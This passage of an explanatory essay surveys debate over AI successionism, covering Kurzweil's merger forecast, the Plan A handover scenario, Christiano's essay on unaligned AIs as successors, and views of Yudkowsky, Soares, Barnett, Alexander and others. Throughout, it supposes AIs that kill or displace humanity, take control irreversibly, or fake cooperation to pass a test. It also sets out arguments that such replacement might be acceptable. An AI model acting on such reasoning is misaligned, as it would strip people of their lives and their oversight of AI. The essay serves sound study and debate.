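Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who has worked at Google, expects people to escape this predicament by merging with AI. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029. He expects that during the 2030s, microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect its outer layer to external computers, where people will do more and more of their thinking. By 2045, he expects this to have expanded human intelligence a millionfold, with biology contributing very little of it, a change he calls the Singularity. He doesn't regard this as the end of humanity, because he believes that going beyond their limits is what makes humans human.

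Others reach the same conclusion out of fear. Torres cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that "we" can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Altman also signed up with a company that hopes to digitise his brain if he dies too soon.

Torres objects that altered descendants would still displace the human species. By the biological definition, this is correct if everyone converts, though it could happen without anyone dying if the digital people really are the same persons who converted. People who refuse to convert are a harder case. They have no real choice if Altman is right that merging is the only way to survive. Otherwise, they need the same protection from enhanced humans as from AIs.

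In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil imagined that a minority of mostly unaltered humans would still be around in 2099, and that laws would protect them out of respect for their successors' human origins. Torres doesn't believe this arrangement would last, and asks why anyone would expect unaltered humans to persist "for more than a brief moment" when they would contribute nothing and use up resources that posthumans could put to "better" purposes.

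The small-share argument partly answers Torres, who gives posthumans a motive for getting rid of people but doesn't say how strong it would be. If humans used 0.01% of the available resources, removing them would make the posthumans about 0.01% richer, and even a slight fondness for people could outweigh that. The first posthumans would also have unaltered parents, friends and perhaps children. So "a brief moment" seems too pessimistic if the posthumans resemble the people they used to be.

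Torres's case is stronger about the long run. The small-share argument shows that keeping people alive would take only a small share of resources, but someone in every generation would still have to want to do it. An arrangement with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Minds that lived through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year might change their politics much faster than that yearly risk implies. Lasting coexistence would need some way to reduce the risk over time, such as Shulman and Bostrom's digital minds that build the same loyalty into their successors.

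### Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal for human life under AI rule is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. Its authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offer it as an alternative to the race to build superintelligence, which they had predicted in an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, would lead to extinction or to an irreversible concentration of power. They don't expect governments to adopt Plan A, but they do intend their account of what would happen if they did as a prediction.

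In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. AI companies must publish all their research, so dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country keeps the means to destroy the other's AI hardware if the deal fails. By about 2035, AIs match the best human experts at nearly everything, and governments almost stop further improvement. Researchers use the delay to develop reliable lie detectors and learn how to give AIs the intended values. People wait until 2040 to allow superintelligence, and then hand control to AIs they have good reason to trust.

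This is control succession without extinction, and the humans in it are very rich. According to a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's launch post, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and a "Citizen's Dividend" increases the average person's wealth by about the same factor. People therefore keep roughly their original share. If their share had fallen to 1%, as in the simplified example, their total income would only have doubled. The plan's epilogue also gives everyone a claim to part of outer space and forbids slavery and torture there.

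Once people have handed over control, their survival depends on whether the AIs have the values that the researchers believed they had. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, doubt that current methods could produce such values. Kokotajlo and his co-authors are more hopeful about a slow approach, but the AI Futures Project's launch post calls Plan A only "the least bad plan we currently know of".

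In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) objects to the plan even if it works, because people would be "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. Teslo can't see what democracy would mean there, at what point most of humanity would have consented to it, or how people would remain useful to one another. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent disempowerment was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying.

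Support for such a handover appears to be common among people who work on AI and rare elsewhere. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) reports a poll of just over 2,000 Americans, who did not consider Silicon Valley's AI utopias desirable. Torres exaggerates in claiming that practically all 8.3 billion people on Earth oppose rule by AI, but has a point that Plan A's supporters haven't thought enough about how the transition would go. If large numbers of people refused to give up power, someone would have to persuade them, wait for them or force them.

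Critics of handover have trouble saying what should happen instead. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is at least as bad or would not last long. In Plan A's defence, its handover would also follow a decade of open research and an international agreement, which is far more consultation than the present race allows.

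That might answer Teslo's worry about consent for the people alive in 2040, but not for their grandchildren, who would inherit rulers they had not chosen and could not remove. They also could do nothing if the researchers had misjudged the AIs, so a permanent handover puts human survival at risk as well as self-government.

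## Whether valuable successors would make up for the loss of humanity

Some successionists would accept even the loss of humanity, provided that the AIs went on to live better lives than people do. Their argument has three premises:

1. Value does not depend on species. If happiness, love or understanding is good in a human, it is just as good in any other being that has it.
2. AIs could have as much of what is valuable as humans have, or far more.
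3. The gain could outweigh what replacement would cost people, namely their lives, their wishes for the future and the descendants they would have had.

If all three are true, the end of humanity could be a change for the better. A much weaker claim is that successors would be worth having if humanity were doomed anyway. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça made this claim in 2024, when they proposed preparing AI successors in case a catastrophe such as a pandemic kills everyone. They still regard human extinction as a tragedy, as Alexandre Erler notes in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024).

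Hardly any well-known critics dispute the premise that beings other than biological humans can have value. Nina Panickssery, who wrote *Why I am not a successionist*, agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that only biological humans could meet. Critics instead doubt that the AIs people are likely to build would have much value, or deny that any amount of value would justify getting rid of people.

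### Which AIs would be good successors

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, took up the question in a 2018 essay, "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" An unaligned AI lacks the goals that its makers or humanity would want it to have. Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more than that. Some AIs might be worth less than 0. A reader pointed out that a worthless AI that spread through space could be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone, because it would also occupy places where valuable alien life might have lived.

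Christiano warned against confusing an AI that deserves moral concern with an AI that would be a good successor. If an AI can suffer, people should not mistreat it, but its plans for the universe may still be terrible. He expected companies to soon be able to make AIs that are extremely good at seeming lovable, and feared that compassionate people would then approve of whatever these AIs wanted. He thought comparing AIs to corporations was just as accurate as the optimists' comparison to children, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if AIs merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and creating dangerous ones.

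Christiano nevertheless believed that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He started from the golden rule, which he thought might apply to aliens as well as people, and developed it into an argument about cooperation that he called "completely insane". In this argument, a civilisation that cannot be sure of building an aligned AI avoids the risk by simulating a planet, letting evolution run until intelligent beings appear, and giving those beings control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world, but beings like its members would evolve in another civilisation's simulation and receive that civilisation's world, so that none would have to accept a 10% chance of extinction.

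Selfish civilisations would take a world without giving one up, so the simulators test the simulated beings and release only those who would make the same offer to others. If a tenth of civilisations would do so, the simulators need about ten attempts. Even selfish people have some reason to make the offer, because they might be taking the test inside such a simulation themselves.

Readers found problems with the test. A cooperative civilisation has to check that the beings it releases are cooperative too, so the simulators would have to predict how the simulated beings would treat simulations of their own. Beings who suspected a test could also fake cooperation. Even if the test works, the argument favours beings who evolved much as humans did, whereas companies train AIs to predict text and complete tasks. Christiano guessed, with great uncertainty, that unaligned AIs flourishing on their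 own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them. That average is consistent with a few good successors among many bad ones. He preferred an aligned AI in any case, because people could then think longer before doing anything irreversible.

### An empty universe

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence would develop goals only loosely related to its training, and that humans would lose any conflict with it. Soares also doubts that those goals would be worth something, as a successionist might hope. In *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* (2023), he wrote that he would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and had fun in ways he could barely understand, but that he expects nobody will be having any fun.

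One of his reasons is that caring about other minds is itself a human value, which an AI would not acquire just by becoming intelligent. He illustrates this with a story in which humans meet the drones of an alien Ant Queen. The drones say they would love to murder the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful. When the humans ask whether conscious beings naturally respect one another, the drones reply that this is "a you thing". The queen is conscious, so she could count as a successor with experiences of her own, but she would leave no one else alive to have any. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who want a universe full of different civilisations cannot give absolute power to a mind that would prevent the others from existing.

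*Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare* gives reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would be conscious. The chess computer Deep Blue outplayed the best grandmasters without feeling anything, and AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reasoner, has no step that involves awareness. Bats and dolphins use different organs to navigate by echoes, and an AI might likewise find another way to do whatever consciousness does for humans. An AI that began with some consciousness might later replace it with something more efficient, since a conscious AI would not necessarily value consciousness.

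These examples show that some kinds of intelligence don't need consciousness. They are weaker evidence about a real superintelligence, because Deep Blue could only play chess and AIXI would need infinite computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares are less confident that a future run by AIs would lack value than they are about human extinction. They allow a small chance that AIs would kill everyone and then build a magnificent civilisation of their own.

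Some philosophers think that knowledge and achievement are good even if nobody experiences them, in which case unconscious successors could have some value. Erler suspects that few people would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even if they became brilliant pianists without ever being aware of it. Soares imagines an AI that fills galaxies with puppet shows that are all different but have no audience. Someone who valued complexity for its own sake would have to call this a success.

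Consciousness doesn't guarantee a good future either. A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that an AI indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of workers that felt pain, if pain was the most efficient way to guide them. Such a universe could be worse than one with no conscious beings.

### Barnett's comparison with real humans

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett traces much of this pessimism to a stereotype of AIs with random goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He thinks AIs trained largely on human writing would absorb human ideas about what matters, even if they didn't share human preferences exactly. He adds that even a paperclip-making AI might take conscious pleasure in its work, and he sees no reason why that should count for less than a person's pleasure in a luxury watch.

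He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If those people are right, consciousness evolved at least twice. Most theories of consciousness explain it in terms of information processing that a machine could also do. However, octopuses are better evidence about evolution than about AI training, because octopuses and humans both have nervous systems that helped animals survive.

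Barnett's best point is that people should compare unaligned AIs with real humans rather than ideal ones. Most humans don't try to maximise the world's happiness. They would probably spend most of the wealth from aligned AI on themselves and their families, and when they create other conscious beings in large numbers, they often do so for food. Barnett concludes that under simple utilitarianism, it may make little difference whether AIs are aligned.

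One commenter who works in the field gave a strong answer to Barnett, who mostly treats happiness as a by-product of economic activity. The commenter argued that nearly all the value in a rich future might come from people who deliberately set out to create good lives. If computers designed for this purpose produced a thousand times as much value as the same computers doing ordinary work, using just 1% of computers this way would produce about ten times as much value as all the rest. The commenter also expects people who don't care about creating good lives to spend their money on status goods, such as land on Earth or the best-looking stars, leaving computing power cheap for those who do.

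Barnett replied that unaligned AIs might include altruists too, perhaps more than humanity does. That is possible. But we know that some people give away fortunes and argue about how to do the most good, and nobody yet has comparable evidence about what an unaligned superintelligence would do with a galaxy's resources.

### Two stories of replacement

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a good and a bad way that AI could replace humanity. In the good scenario, AIs resemble people but are smarter. They live peacefully with humans for a time, some humans and AIs merge, and eventually the AIs and cyborgs leave to settle the galaxy. They remember people fondly, argue about politics, and make beautiful art that humans couldn't understand. The humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robot lovers to one another.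 In the bad scenario, an unconscious AI kills everyone, turns the galaxy into paperclips and erases all record of humanity.

Like Faggella, Alexander thinks a happy ending requires successors that are conscious. He would also be more willing to accept them if they were separate individuals rather than a hive mind, and if they cared about art, science and philosophy. Any capable AI would study physics because physics is useful, but it might not care about music, which may be an accident of how human brains work. Curiosity may not come automatically either. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* that a smart AI that lacked the emotion of curiosity would not need to give it to itself.

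Alexander doesn't expect merger to preserve these traits. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. He thinks that by the time people can truly merge with AI, the combination will be worse than AI by itself.

Alexander argues that even successors with all the right traits would not be entitled to take the Earth by force. He imagines an advanced alien fleet coming to kill everyone. Though the aliens are conscious and have hopes and dreams, he would use any trick to stop them, and he bets that Larry Page would too. Nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander puts the rights to life, liberty and property before any comparison of whose civilisation is better. He would most readily accept replacement by AIs that did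 not want to replace people by force. His position protects existing humans but does not require the species to last forever, since humanity may die out even in the future he considers good.

### Living people and the species

Valuable successors would gain very little by taking humanity's small share of resources, which also counts against killing people for their sake. A strict utilitarian might still favor killing them, because even a ten-thousandth of a galaxy could support far more than eight billion digital minds. But a theory that permits a very rich majority to kill a minority for its land is hard to accept.

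Barnett agrees that human extinction would be very bad, mainly because everyone alive would die. He finds the goal of protecting living people compelling, but not the goal of preserving the species for its own sake, which seems to him a form of speciesism. He argues that without a cure for aging, people now alive will die over the next several decades anyway, and he does not think it would be far worse if they all died at once.

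Whether one cares more about living people or about the species has large consequences for policy. Suppose that delaying a cure for aging by 100 years would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That would save 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, on average, but nearly all eight billion would die of other causes before the cure arrived. Someone who cared only about living people would refuse the delay, though someone who cared most about the species might accept it.

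Barnett thinks that substantially delaying AI would probably do people alive today more harm than good if the risk of extinction is below one in three. He draws on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a risk of that size is acceptable if each doubling of income adds as much to people's well-being as the last. In versions where extra wealth soon stops helping much, the acceptable risk is far lower, unless AI also prolongs life.

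This leaves out that living people care about what happens after they die. When eight billion people die over several decades, most leave behind children, friends or work that others can continue, but if they all died in the same week, nobody would be left. A grandmother who wants her grandchildren to grow up cares about particular people rather than an abstract category, and her wish should count even if one cares only about the living.

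### Preferring one's own kind

Panickssery defends this sort of attachment. She compares acceptable change to apes evolving into humans, with each generation raising the next. She compares unacceptable change to chimpanzees breeding llamas for meat until the llamas became clever and good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over. The llamas might be better creatures, but the chimpanzees' line would have ended. She doesn't object to speed alone. She thinks she could perhaps accept her family's remote descendants as her own if the family lived in a fast, accurate simulation and every generation had a full life there.

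She traces her preference to biology. A commenter objected that biology had also given them a desire to hurt opponents, which they worked hard to suppress. This is a good objection to using biology as a justification, since people can have a drive without approving of it, but most people do approve of loving their families after thinking it over. The same commenter pointed out that humans can love beings outside their family, and might one day love some AIs more than people. That would be a reason to want such AIs around, but not a reason to want one's children gone.

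Laine distrusts any attempt to name the valuable thing that successors would have more of. In one parable, a "forest successionist" meets a walker enjoying a forest and offers plastic plants that are greener, livelier and better in every way the walker can name. The walker still wants the real forest. Laine thinks people who reduce value to one abstract quantity make the same mistake as the forest successionist. If that quantity is complexity, for example, random noise is best of all on one standard definition. Laine instead recommends "a certain territoriality", by which people may defend their place in the universe without first proving that they are its best possible occupants.

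The sharpest criticism of Laine's parable came from a commenter who found its plastic plants too easy a target. The commenter instead imagined a living superforest, with climbable trees the size of redwoods, peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes, and would happily replace many ordinary forests with it. The parable gives no reason to object to that replacement. But the commenter would not replace every forest, because variety has value too, and the same reasoning favours having both AIs and humans over AIs alone.

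The commenter also argued that territoriality is self-defeating. If people may pursue their own goals without justifying them, the founders of AI companies may build superintelligence and the superintelligence may claim the universe. If Laine instead names something that makes people valuable, AIs might turn out to have more of it. Laine could answer that everyone may keep what is theirs but not take what belongs to others, which is close to Alexander's position. But such rights protect people better against being killed than against dwindling. The commenter, who anticipated such an answer, noted that humans could gradually lose their place without anyone violating their property rights.

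People also differ in how much they care about future humans. Another commenter felt no more attachment to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilisation of that time. People who feel this way are free not to have children, but their preference doesn't seem to entitle them to decide for everyone else whether humanity continues.

### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, believes that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would require force or trickery. But in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he mostly asks why successionism spreads, not whether it is right. He argues that it relieves several tensions. People who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they want to see themselves as good. They are sad about becoming obsolete and dread extinction. They also want to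 be on the winning side of history, and they know from centuries of experience that technology usually makes life better. Seeing AI as humanity's rightful heir eases these tensions by making its builders heroes and leaving them less to mourn.

Kulveit thinks people build the ideology of AI succession from older ideas and feelings, including disgust at human cruelty, the fight against racism and the image of AIs as children. AIs can spread it too, because people may protect chatbots that claim to be conscious.

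A critical reader replied that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit said he had notes for such an essay. The criticism is fair, because explaining why people hold a view does not refute it. Medicine, for example, works even though fear of death draws people to it. Another reader doubted the explanation, suspecting that most successionists never felt the fear or sadness.

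In an appendix, Kulveit argues, without relying on anyone's motives, that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and even be desirable, then argue as if they had shown that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Christiano's simulated civilisations and Alexander's artistic robots support only the modest claim. To support the stronger one, a successionist needs evidence about the AIs that companies are actually building. Barnett offers some when he points to their training on human writing, but this would be little reassurance about the agents Sutton hopes to build, which are meant to learn from their own experience instead.
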